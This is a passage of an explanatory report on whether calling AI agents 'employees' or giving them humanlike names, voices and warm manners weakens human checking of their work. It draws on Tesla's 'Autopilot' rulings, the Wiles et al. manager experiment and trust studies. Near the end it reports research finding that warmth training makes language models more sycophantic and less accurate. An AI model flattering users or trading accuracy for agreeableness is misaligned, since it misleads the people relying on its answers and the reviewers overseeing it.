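|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Feet away from the pedals | 37% | 30% | 25% | 37% | 25% |
| Phone calls | 34% | 26% | 27% | 26% | 22% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
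| Watching a video | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Napping | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

"Autopilot" stands out from the other four names, which differ much less from one another. That name made the most difference to moderately risky behaviour, such as taking one's hands off the wheel. Few people thought any of the systems would let them sleep.

Names can also make people too cautious. Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Only 27% of respondents thought going hands-free with it would be safe.

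The survey measured what people infer from a name alone, and few respondents had driven such a car. "Autopilot" was also famous by 2018, so some were probably thinking of Tesla's publicity as well as the word. Teoh draws the modest conclusion that people can't learn to use a system from its name, but that the name is still information and shouldn't mislead.

### What the regulators did

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. In 109 crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 59 of these, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact.

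NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot" in its final paragraph, writing that it "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control" and may invite them to trust the system too much. Other carmakers, it noted, use words like "assist", "sense" or "team". But NHTSA attributed the defect to the combination of a permissive system and weak checks on attention, not to the name, and noted that the drivers who crashed had satisfied those checks. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched off its own steering when the driver persisted, which discouraged drivers from staying involved. Tesla's recall in December 2023 addressed the controls but left the name unchanged. Krisher reports in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* that an NHTSA official emailed Tesla in May 2024 to request, but not require, that it "revisit its communications".

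California had more power over the name because its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers and can punish misleading advertising. The DMV began investigating in May 2021 and filed an administrative complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Meanwhile, the legislature passed SB 1398, which since 2023 has barred carmakers and dealers from giving a partly automated feature a name that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself.

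Tesla argued that the California DMV had implicitly approved the names by doing nothing about them for years, and that the advertising rules restricted truthful speech protected by the constitution. After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found against Tesla and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. In December, the DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it agreed that both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. But it permanently shelved the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

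Tesla could comply by dropping the name or by confirming that its cars could operate without active human monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem", but a driver misled by the name may not know it until something goes wrong.

The California DMV confirmed on 17 February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, so neither licence was suspended (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that Tesla asked a Los Angeles court that same month to vacate the department's order, which it called "deeply flawed". Customers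 have had less success than the regulator. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian owners bring class action claims over Tesla's self-driving promises, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). That ruling was about whether the owners could sue as a group.

### Did the name change anyone's driving?

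Tesla's change of name is a poor test of whether a product's name affects how well drivers supervise it. In January 2026, as the department's deadline approached, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, according to Electrek (2026). If Californians now supervise their Teslas better, it would be very hard to say why, because the product disappeared along with the name and the recall had already changed how the car checked that drivers were paying attention.

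An experiment on real roads offers better evidence. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, trained 90 drivers to use Cadillac's Super Cruise under an invented name. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its capabilities and convenience, while the rest learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both sets of materials gave the same basic safety information and contained nothing false. Each participant then drove about 31 miles of highway with a researcher in the passenger seat.

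The AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals for longer than the other group, according to a summary by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which funded the work. They were also more likely to take five seconds or more to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. More of them believed the car would react to a construction worker standing in the road, though they had been told in training that it wouldn't. Yet nearly everyone in both groups knew they had to pay continuous attention. This is probably the most useful finding for thinking about office agents, because it suggests that people can know the rule and still supervise less closely.

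The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because the training changed along with it. A new "AI employee" also tends to come with a job description and an email promoting it, so the experiment is a fair model of the whole practice. It gives much weaker support to a rule that would change only the name.

Experience might correct a mistaken first impression. In a 2013 simulator study described by Singer and Jenness, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or overly negative descriptions of adaptive cruise control. Over three drives, the participants' beliefs became more accurate, and those who hadn't been told about the system's problems ended up trusting it least. But in a follow-up on real roads, drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. A manager who reviews a mostly reliable agent is in a similar position, because the errors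 that matter are rare.

A survey of experienced drivers suggests that names are not the main influence on how people treat driver-assistance systems. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed about 200 regular users of each of three systems, Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist and Autopilot. All three groups reported doing more non-driving activities when the system was on. According to IIHS's announcement of the results, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. If the name were the main influence, Autopilot should have had the highest share. Super Cruise's hands-free design probably mattered more, though the owners chose their own cars and the groups may have differed to begin with.

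### From the car to the office

The name "Autopilot" overstated what the car could do, and the department could show this by comparing the two. "AI employee" is harder to call false. The agent Heath Ledger does process invoices, and everyone knows it isn't a person. Calling it an employee is more likely to affect who seems responsible for checking its work, which a law against misleading claims doesn't address. ServiceNow's "Autonomous Workforce" is closer to "Autopilot" because it implies how much supervision the product needs.

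A word that is safe in one industry may not be safe in another, which is a good reason not to copy lists of approved words between them. NHTSA counted "team" among the cautious terms because it suggests that the driver is working with the machine and supervising it. In an office, "teammate" is one of the terms that worry critics, and it might lead a manager to think that a capable colleague has already dealt with the matter.

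A driver may have five seconds to notice a stopped truck, while a manager can keep a packet all afternoon and ask for the original invoice. But regulators won't learn about what the manager misses. Carmakers must report certain crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which has given the agency hundreds to study. Firms don't report the forged invoices they paid because nobody read them.

### An agent that only the staff use

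If Heath Ledger dealt only with the firm's own trained staff, the firm could give it almost any name, face or reporting line, and almost any title that doesn't require a licence. The law is much clearer about who is liable for the agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

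These rules prevent the firm from blaming the agent, but they don't cover a manager who privately blames it and stops reading what it sends. Some older laws come closer to doing so. Companies listed in the United States must maintain internal controls over their financial reporting, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires their managements to assess those controls every year. If payment approval is one of the controls and the manager signs without looking, the control has failed, whether the agent that sent the packet is called "Heath Ledger" or "invoice processor". A private firm of the same size has no such duty and can decide how carefully to check its payments.

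Human resources departments will soon face more legal requirements for AI agents than finance departments. From December 2027, a company in Munich that uses an agent to rank job applicants will need a trained person to oversee it, and the system's design will have to help that person stay alert to automation bias. That would give the company some reason to reconsider introducing the agent as "Anna from recruitment". Its accounts department could still list an agent called "Heath Ledger" on the organisation chart and give it monthly performance reviews without having to explain this to anyone.

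## Does calling an AI agent an employee make reviewers less careful?

A firm that lists an invoice agent named Heath Ledger on its finance team's org chart probably breaks no law or developer policy. Whether this is a problem depends largely on whether the agent's title makes the manager who approves its payments check them less carefully. The most direct evidence is an experiment that Wiles and colleagues ran on the managers they surveyed. According to The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Wiles came across the practice at a conference in October 2025, where two human resources executives said that treating agents like real employees raised productivity.

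Across all the managers, calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on how well they checked its work. Managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organization charts did worse at checking documents when they thought an "AI employee" had drafted them. This second result made headlines, but it comes from a much smaller group of managers.

### How the experiment worked

Of the 1,261 managers in the survey, 857 returned about a week later for the experiment. Wiles and colleagues excluded 44 who failed an attention check (an instruction to "answer number 3" in the middle of a list of questions) and analysed the remaining 813.

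Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, and could highlight text, flag errors and leave comments. Human resources managers all received the same job descriptions, and finance managers all received the same budget documents, in an order that varied from person to person.

The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three stories about where the documents came from. In the finance version, the 261 managers in the AI tool group read that they had drafted the budgets themselves with a generative AI tool they had "recently started using". The 274 in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3, "your AI employee", had drafted them. ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisation chart. The other 278 read much the same about a human called Alex, a recent hire who had done a similar job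 at another company.

After the review, managers decided whether to ask for another reviewer and rated their confidence in signing off. They also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the firm's leadership and the AI system.

### Scoring a review

A manager could find every error by flagging every line, so a count of the errors found isn't enough. Wiles and colleagues combined two measures. Precision (P) is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall (R) is the share of the real errors that the manager flags. Their main score, F1, is

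F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Suppose the documents contain ten planted errors. A manager who flags eight passages and is right about four has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.4, which gives an F1 of 0.44. Another manager flags six passages and is right about three, so precision is still 0.5, but recall falls to 0.3 and F1 to 0.375. The difference of 0.069 equals the drop that Wiles and colleagues reported for managers at firms with agents on the chart. In this example, the second manager misses one more of the ten errors than the first.

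Even in the AI tool group, where nobody called the AI an employee, managers caught only 41% of the errors on average, though about 70% of their flags were correct. Four minutes per document isn't long, and real reviewers may do better.

Managers who flagged nothing are the clearest case of poor vigilance, but they have no F1 score. The F1 results also cover only the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents. The "AI employee" label didn't significantly change how many people failed to submit, so the missing scores probably don't explain the results, but the experiment provides little evidence about outright rubber-stamping.

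### No effect on managers as a whole

Across the whole sample, the AI employee group's F1 score was 0.003 lower than the AI tool group's 0.48, a difference far too small to distinguish from zero. The standard error is 0.019, so an average drop of more than about 0.04 would be hard to reconcile with the data. The employee group requested a further review, at a possible cost, 48% of the time, compared with 46% for the tool group, a difference also well within the range of chance. Managers in the employee group assigned about three more points of responsibility to the AI system, but this difference was not significant at the usual threshold.

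Managers checked work attributed to the human Alex no better than work attributed to the tool, and the two groups' F1 scores differed by 0.001. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass's article for an MIT research initiative, reports that managers were most careful when they thought a human had done the work, but the study's March 2026 draft doesn't support this for managers in general.

The experiment may have understated any effect the label had, so its null result warrants caution. When Wiles and colleagues asked who had drafted the documents, about 76% of the AI tool group answered correctly, against about 89% of the AI employee group. The rest may have forgotten or misread the premise. Real staff who deal with Heath Ledger every day are unlikely to forget what their firm calls it.

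The label also had no significant effect on whether managers wanted to adopt AI tools at work. About 89% of the AI tool group already wanted to, which left little room for an increase. But the label made managers 11 percentage points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee.

### Managers whose firms list agents on the chart

The results differ for managers who said in the survey before the experiment that their company lists AI agents on its charts. The manager above Heath Ledger is in this group.

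| Outcome at firms with agents on the chart | AI tool group | Effect of the "AI employee" label | Approximate 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.069 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| Asked for a further review at a possible cost | 50% | +22 points | +10 to +34 |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points | −17 to −2 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | +3 to +14 |

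Wiles and colleagues plot 90% intervals without printing their end points, so the end points in the table are estimated from the paper's standard errors. The interval for F1 is wide enough to include both a drop that a firm would hardly notice and a drop of more than a quarter in managers' scores. A stricter 95% interval would only just exclude zero.

At firms without agents on the chart, the label did not significantly affect any of these four outcomes. The estimated effect on F1 was slightly positive, at 0.015.

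In the earlier survey, 66% of managers at firms with agents on the org chart said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers.

### Was asking for another review a mistake?

Wiles and colleagues asked managers twice whether they wanted to escalate for another review. With nothing at stake, nearly everyone did, including 97% of the AI tool group. That result wasn't very informative, so they asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who requested another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had.

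When another review had a price, 50% of the AI tool group at firms with agents on their org chart asked for one. The AI employee label raised that by 22 percentage points (44% in relative terms). Wiles sees this as reviewers passing the job to someone else, and some later material supports that reading. Ragnar Heil, who builds and writes about AI agents, described a newer version of the paper in November 2026. In it, Wiles and colleagues call the pattern a "hot potato" effect and suggest that another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

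The results can also be read more charitably. Under the ticket rules, asking for another review was usually the right choice, because most managers caught fewer than half the errors. At firms with agents on the chart, managers who read about ALEX-3 made the choice that matched their own performance about 17 percentage points more often than those who read about the tool. They checked less well but were then more likely to get help, as a firm would want.

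The managers may still not have known they had checked badly. When most people have done poorly, any push towards asking for help will make more of their choices correct, even if none of them can tell how well they did. The label had no significant effect on a separate measure, which compared managers' decisions with their own assessment of their work.

Nobody carried out the further reviews, so the experiment can't show whether a second reviewer would have caught errors the first missed. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who co-wrote the paper, told Rogelberg that the pattern creates "churn and excess overhead" for colleagues. That is plausible, but the experiment counted requests for further review and didn't measure anyone's time.

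### The gap between felt and enforceable responsibility

Wiles and colleagues explain the results with the accountability wedge, the gap between who seems responsible and who can face consequences. When a manager delegates work to a person, that person can lose a bonus, and the manager still expects to answer for the team. A manager can also delegate work to an "AI employee", but it can't face consequences.

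Wiles suspects that managers blame an AI employee's mistakes on technical staff or on the executives who pushed for the idea, according to The Star. Krass reports that a manager interviewed for the study, whose firm has an agent called Kevin, described how people there talk about errors: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

Some of the data fit this account. Given the same label, managers at firms with agents on their org chart took less responsibility and checked less well than other managers. Reading about a human Alex also made managers about eight points more willing to give feedback to whoever had drafted the documents, while reading about ALEX-3 barely changed their willingness. If managers don't expect to develop an AI employee as they would a junior colleague, they have less reason to go through its work line by line.

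The human employee group is harder to explain this way. Managers who read about the human Alex assigned 12 more points of responsibility to their team than the AI tool group did, yet they checked just as well. Sharing blame evidently doesn't necessarily make people careless. Wiles and colleagues could reply that these managers still kept most of the responsibility, 56 points out of 100, and that a team, unlike ALEX-3, can face consequences. But then the explanation depends on who receives the blame, which the experiment wasn't set up to test.

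Another difficulty is that managers divided up the responsibility after they had finished reviewing. Some may have checked carelessly for another reason, such as trust in ALEX-3, and then blamed the AI because they suspected they had missed errors. The paper also doesn't show that the managers who took less responsibility were the ones who checked less well. A better test would be to tell some managers in advance that they personally answer for ALEX-3's errors and see whether the drop in F1 disappears. Wiles and colleagues sensibly recommend that firms give every agent an accountable human owner, but they didn't test this.

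### How strong is the evidence from these firms?

Wiles and colleagues don't say how many of the 813 managers worked at firms with agents on the chart. If the share was 23%, as in the survey, there were about 187, or roughly 60 in each of the three groups, and slightly fewer had an F1 score. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a drop of about 0.09 or more. When a study this small finds a significant effect, the estimate is often too large, so a repeat would probably find a drop smaller than 0.069.

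It is also unclear whether the researchers planned this comparison in advance. Bedard's public registry entry lists error detection, escalation, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI as the main outcomes, but it doesn't mention organisation charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. According to Heil, the split by chart use wasn't the main one the researchers registered. This matters because anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group in which something looks significant. Wiles and colleagues did have a theoretical reason for this split, which is that a label should matter more where the organisation treats it as real. Chance alone would also rarely produce an escalation result as strong as theirs. The F1 result is weaker, because a difference that large would turn up about 3% of the time even if the label's effect were the same at both kinds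 of firm.

Apart from chance, the pattern could reflect other differences between firms, because Wiles and colleagues randomised the label but not whether firms list agents on their organisation charts. Firms that do are larger, encourage AI use more, and had more middle managers and fewer executives in the sample. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern, and none did. They don't report a similar check for seniority, and middle managers may be more used to sending work upwards.

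The scenario gives another reason to doubt that the chart is what matters. Everyone in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 appeared on their department's chart, but managers whose real employers didn't list AI agents on their charts still checked as well as ever. Something about working at a firm that does list them, perhaps months of experience with real agents, seems to have made the label matter. A manager at such a firm may have learned that someone else always checks an AI employee's work afterward. If so, reading less and escalating more would partly be a habit of the job.

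### A problem with the comparison group

Wiles and colleagues also compared ALEX-3 with the human Alex, to rule out the possibility that the word "employee" alone explained the result. They report that the AI employee label had a worse effect at firms with agents on the chart, whether the baseline was the tool or the human. The second comparison adds no evidence for this difference, because the model assumes that the human label has the same effect at both kinds of firm. Switching the baseline therefore can't change the estimate, and in both tables the label's effect on F1 is worse by exactly 0.084 at firms with agents on the chart.

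A separate analysis in the paper does let the human label's effect vary. At firms with agents on the org chart, the estimated F1 is about 0.05 higher in the human employee group than in the tool group, and the rate of requests for further review is about 14 points lower. This supports the view that managers at these firms treat an AI employee differently from a human one, although these estimates are as uncertain as the others for these firms.

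The same assumption may exaggerate the headline drop. The model estimates how managers at these firms normally perform by pooling the tool and human groups, so the human group's better scores raise the baseline. The model's figures imply an F1 of about 0.465 for the tool group at these firms, but those managers actually averaged 0.44. Measured against that average, the drop would be closer to 0.045 than 0.069. This is rough arithmetic, since the model also adjusts for how well each manager had reviewed a document in the earlier survey. Performance would still have declined, but about 60 managers per group are too few to reliably distinguish a drop of that size from zero.

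### More than a label

The stories about the tool and ALEX-3 differ in more than the word "employee". The tool is new to the manager, while ALEX-3 has been on the team for six months. People reasonably check a new tool more closely than one they have used for half a year without trouble. The manager used the tool to draft the documents, but ALEX-3 drafted them itself. ALEX-3 also has a name, a manager and a place on the chart.

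The human employee group partly addresses this. The human Alex had also been on the team for six months, reported to the manager and appeared on the chart, but managers didn't check Alex's work any less carefully. Time on the team therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, Alex was also described as "a recent hire", which might have made managers more cautious, and the description of ALEX-3 included nothing similar.

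Like the experiment on Cadillac's driver-assistance system, this one tested a whole way of presenting a system, not each part separately. No group read about an AI tool named Alex, or about an unnamed agent with a place on the org chart. The experiment therefore can't show whether a ban on human names would help, or whether the name is harmless and the reporting line makes reviewers less careful.

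### Why some reports say 18%

The best-known result of this research is probably that managers caught 18% fewer errors when an AI employee did the work. That figure comes from a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard, Hsu and Lisa Krayer. The figure is 16% in the March draft of the paper and 17% in the version Heil described.

The 16% is the relative drop in F1 (0.069 divided by 0.44). The article doesn't seem to explain the 18%, but it probably refers to recall, which is closer to what most people mean by catching errors. Recall fell by 0.071 at firms with agents on the chart, which is 18% of the recall of about 0.393 that the model's figures imply for the tool group there. If this is right, the two numbers describe the same managers and reviews, and the gap between them is unimportant.

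A more serious problem is that some coverage leaves out context. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of the Harvard Business Review article, cites "a study of more than 1,200 managers" but doesn't mention that the 18% figure came from a smaller group. O’Donnell also presents the 18% and the 44% rise in escalation as results for people in general. A reader would reasonably conclude that over a thousand managers had become less careful on average, when the average hadn't measurably changed. The Star, which republished a New York Times article, did tell readers that the source of the documents generally made little difference. Krass and Human Resources Director also limited the finding to firms with agents on the org chart.

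Rogelberg also says that in the experiment, the AI employee group was 7% more concerned about losing their jobs to AI and had 10% less trust in how their firms would use it. The first figure almost certainly comes from the survey. Kelly Services' *Technology & innovation*, a digest of the Harvard Business Review article, links the 7% to managers whose own companies call AI a teammate. In the experiment, the label had no significant effect on worry about job security. The survey result is a correlation, and firms that call AI a teammate may also be cutting staff.

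The researchers are less opposed to AI employees than the coverage implies. Kropp told Rogelberg that they aren't telling firms to avoid naming their AI systems or putting them on the org chart. They want firms that do so to expect people's behavior to change and to manage that change.

### Has anyone repeated it?

The paper is still a working draft, and nobody seems to have published a replication. The closest related work, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), examines whether people hold a human more responsible for an error when the human works with an AI. Participants read about a bank employee who assesses loan applications with either an AI system or a second employee, and about an error the team makes. Such an effect would not necessarily contradict the accountability wedge, because the participants are judging someone else's mistake, while the managers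 were judging their own work. If both patterns hold, a manager could feel less responsible for an agent's error while others hold them more responsible for it.

In a useful replication, researchers would publicly register the comparison, then recruit several hundred managers from firms that already list AI agents on their organization charts. They would vary the agent's name, job title and reporting line separately, and have someone carry out the further reviews that managers ask for.

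## How do humanlike names, voices and manners affect trust and checking?

Researchers have tested the effects of names, photographs, voices and friendly manners on thousands of people using chatbots and other software. Most were members of the public looking for facts or advice, so the findings are only a rough guide to how a manager treats invoices handled by an AI agent with a human name.

These experiments also measure different things. In many, people rate how much they trust a system. Others record whether people accept its answers, which reveals overreliance when the researchers know an answer is wrong. Counting the errors a reviewer catches comes closest to the manager's job, but it is rare outside the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. A result on one measure may not hold for the others. A manager may call an agent untrustworthy in a survey but still approve everything it sends because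 the queue is long, or may trust the agent but recalculate every total out of habit.

### Older experiments

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a self-driving car, and some had the same self-driving car with the name Iris and a woman's voice. The last group trusted their car most, judging by their answers, behaviour and heart rates. Because that car had both a name and a voice, the experiment can't show which mattered.

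A humanlike presentation may also help a system keep people's trust after it makes mistakes. De Visser and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a person, and made the advice less reliable as the session went on. The more human the adviser seemed, the better people's trust held up. That would be worrying in an office, where a manager should check a humanlike agent's work more after it makes a few errors.

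Khadpe and colleagues (2020) varied only the metaphor that introduced a chatbot, which a hidden person was operating. Before using it, the 260 participants read that it was like a toddler, for example, or like something more expert. Those who read a metaphor suggesting low competence liked the chatbot better afterwards and were more willing to use it again, presumably because it beat their expectations. The study measured opinions and did not plant errors, so it doesn't show how modest labels affect checking, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to give AI such labels. A modest label might make people check more, or it might leave them pleasantly surprised and less careful the next time.

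### Names, photographs and voices

In the best recent test of a human name, the name had no effect by itself. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, showed 1,256 people each one of eight versions of an AI financial adviser. The versions varied in whether the adviser had a human photograph or a computer image, a human name or a bot code, and a humanlike or machine-like writing style. The researchers then asked participants how human the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky its advice felt.

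Cohen's *d* expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The humanlike writing made the adviser seem slightly more human (*d* = 0.18), the photograph had a borderline effect (*d* = 0.13), and the name had almost none (*d* = 0.005). None of the three significantly changed people's emotional trust in the adviser or their trust in its competence.

Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism, seeing human qualities in things that aren't human, increases trust. They base this on a correlation in which participants who felt the adviser was more human also trusted it more, whichever version they saw. Some of them may simply have liked the adviser and rated it highly on everything. This matters for a usage policy because a developer can forbid features such as a name or a photograph, but can't forbid users from feeling that an agent is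 human.

Participants who said they knew a lot about finance tended to think the advice riskier when they found the adviser more human. There was no clear link among those who said they knew little. A finance manager might therefore be less swayed by a humanlike persona than the average customer, although this too is a correlation.

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, went further and measured behaviour. In their main experiment, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted for a few minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told everyone it was an AI. They varied its design, giving some versions a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times. Separately, they varied its sociability, instructing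 some versions to be warm and empathetic, ask friendly follow-up questions and adapt to the user's style.

The most humanlike version seemed more human, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and people engaged with it more (*d* = 0.25), but they didn't trust it more. In a trust game, a player hands over points in the hope that the other side will return a share of the gain. Participants entrusted almost exactly as many points to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.002), and further tests ruled out even a small difference of 0.2. The humanlike versions didn't seem more competent or intelligent either, which may explain why people didn't trust them more.

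The averages hide some differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version with the humanlike design but without the added warmth. These results are tentative, with only about 100 people per version in each country, but they suggest that a global rule based on American reactions could suit other markets poorly.

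This is strong evidence against the idea that a humanlike chatbot automatically wins people's trust, but much weaker evidence about checking. Giving points to a chatbot after a chat about dinner is very different from approving a payment, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that results might differ for financial or medical advice. They also did the work at Google, which sells chatbots, though they have made the conversations available.

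A voice may affect trust more than a name does. Cohn and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 Americans answers from a simulated language model, as text alone or with speech, and those who also heard the answers rated them as more accurate. Reani and colleagues reported that participants who saw the system as more human also thought its information more accurate and worried less about the consequences of errors. But Cohn and colleagues measured ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether listeners would miss more errors in a document. Most office agents still deliver their work in writing, which a reviewer can reread.

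Even believing that an adviser is human may not make people much more likely to be persuaded. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from either a language model or a person. Of those advised by the model, 94% recognized it as an AI. The few who thought it was human were somewhat more likely to be persuaded, but the group was too small to draw a conclusion. About half of those advised by a person thought they were talking to an AI, and this made no difference to how often they were persuaded.

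### "Tool", "teammate" or "machine"

Critics of "AI employees" often suggest that firms should call their agents tools, but the most relevant experiment offers only limited support for this. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) made three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In the first study, 470 American adults watched one of the videos or none. Those who saw the companion video were more inclined to think that language models can have mental capacities such as intentions and memory.

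In a second study, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The videos changed people's beliefs as before, but had almost no effect on how often they went along with Theta:

| Video | Agreed with Theta's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Machines | 75% |
| Tools | 74% |
| Companions | 77% |

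These differences could easily be due to chance. The one exception to the pattern was that people who had seen the machine video agreed with Theta's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups. They accepted 87% of the consistent answers, slightly more than average, so they weren't more suspicious in general. They seem to have been a little better at noticing when an answer contradicted itself.

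The tool video had no such effect, so replacing "teammate" with "tool" may not fix the problem. The machine video explained how language models generate text, which made it closer to a short lesson than a label. It also didn't protect people against wrong answers that were consistent, and a forged invoice with matching totals would pose the same kind of problem. People in this study went along with Theta's wrong answers slightly more often than its right ones.

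Direct comparisons of AI as a "teammate" and as a "tool" disagree about trust. In an online experiment with 778 people, those who worked with a commercial language model as a teammate trusted it more than those who worked with it as a tool. *What's in a Name? Implications of AI Roles* (*Human Factors*, 2026) reports that people who already saw an AI as a teammate were more willing to accept it. But when the researchers presented it as a teammate, some measures of acceptance fell after they controlled for how much of a mind people thought it had.

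One reason may be that staff don't believe the label. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues asked 217 people to imagine working with an AI as either a teammate or a tool, and found that people's own view of its role did not always match the one they were given. Staff may also resent the label. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Harris-Watson warns that the term "teammate" could make people "resist it or feel like the organization is devaluing them". A reviewer who resents an AI teammate might check its work more closely or avoid the AI altogether.

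Some professionals become more cautious. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers described how they decide whether to use language models. When a model began to feel like a collaborator, several became unsure who would answer for its errors, and they delayed using it, limited its role or avoided it. "It's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore," said a user experience researcher. Wiles and colleagues describe the same confusion about responsibility, but the managers they studied showed less caution, perhaps because the designers and developers could decide whether to use the model at all, while a manager with an AI agent on the organization chart has to deal with whatever work it produces.

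None of these comparisons measured how many errors people caught, so they can't show whether reviewers catch fewer when an agent is called a "teammate" instead of a "tool". Their findings on trust also conflict, which suggests that the label's effect depends heavily on the setting.

### A friendly manner

An agent's tone has the clearest link to overreliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on three. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot. The rest used a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and offered to keep exploring the topic. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension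 recorded the pages they visited.

A warm manner roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. By a rough calculation from the coefficients, a typical participant would accept about 35% of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers and 53% of the warm one's. Because there were so few participants, the true effect could be anywhere from a slight increase in the odds to a quadrupling.

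The warm manner didn't significantly reduce how often people got these questions right. That is possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may pick another wrong one. Agreeing with the chatbot therefore doesn't always lower their score. A manager who approves or rejects an invoice has fewer ways to be wrong, and agreeing with a bad recommendation is usually the expensive mistake.

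The warm chatbot appears to have affected what people concluded, but it did not significantly change how often they checked. Whether they checked seemed to depend mostly on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did.

Warmth also increased agreement by almost as much when the chatbot was right, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it is right or wrong. A firm whose agent is nearly always right could see fewer needless rejections and conclude that the friendly persona was a success, even though a few more bad invoices went through.

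This is one modest experiment, and agreement with wrong answers was one of several outcomes the researchers tested. It needs to be repeated with people who review documents for a living. Still, it measured behaviour and held the content constant, which few studies of personas have done.

### How a persona changes the agent's own answers

In the experiments above, the researchers mostly tried to change how people saw the AI while keeping its answers the same. In practice, an operator writes the persona into the system prompt, which can change the model's answers. The work itself may then get worse, giving the manager a second problem.

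The main evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation, while preserving its meaning. They then trained five language models on the rewritten responses and compared each model with its original version on questions with verifiable answers.

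| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
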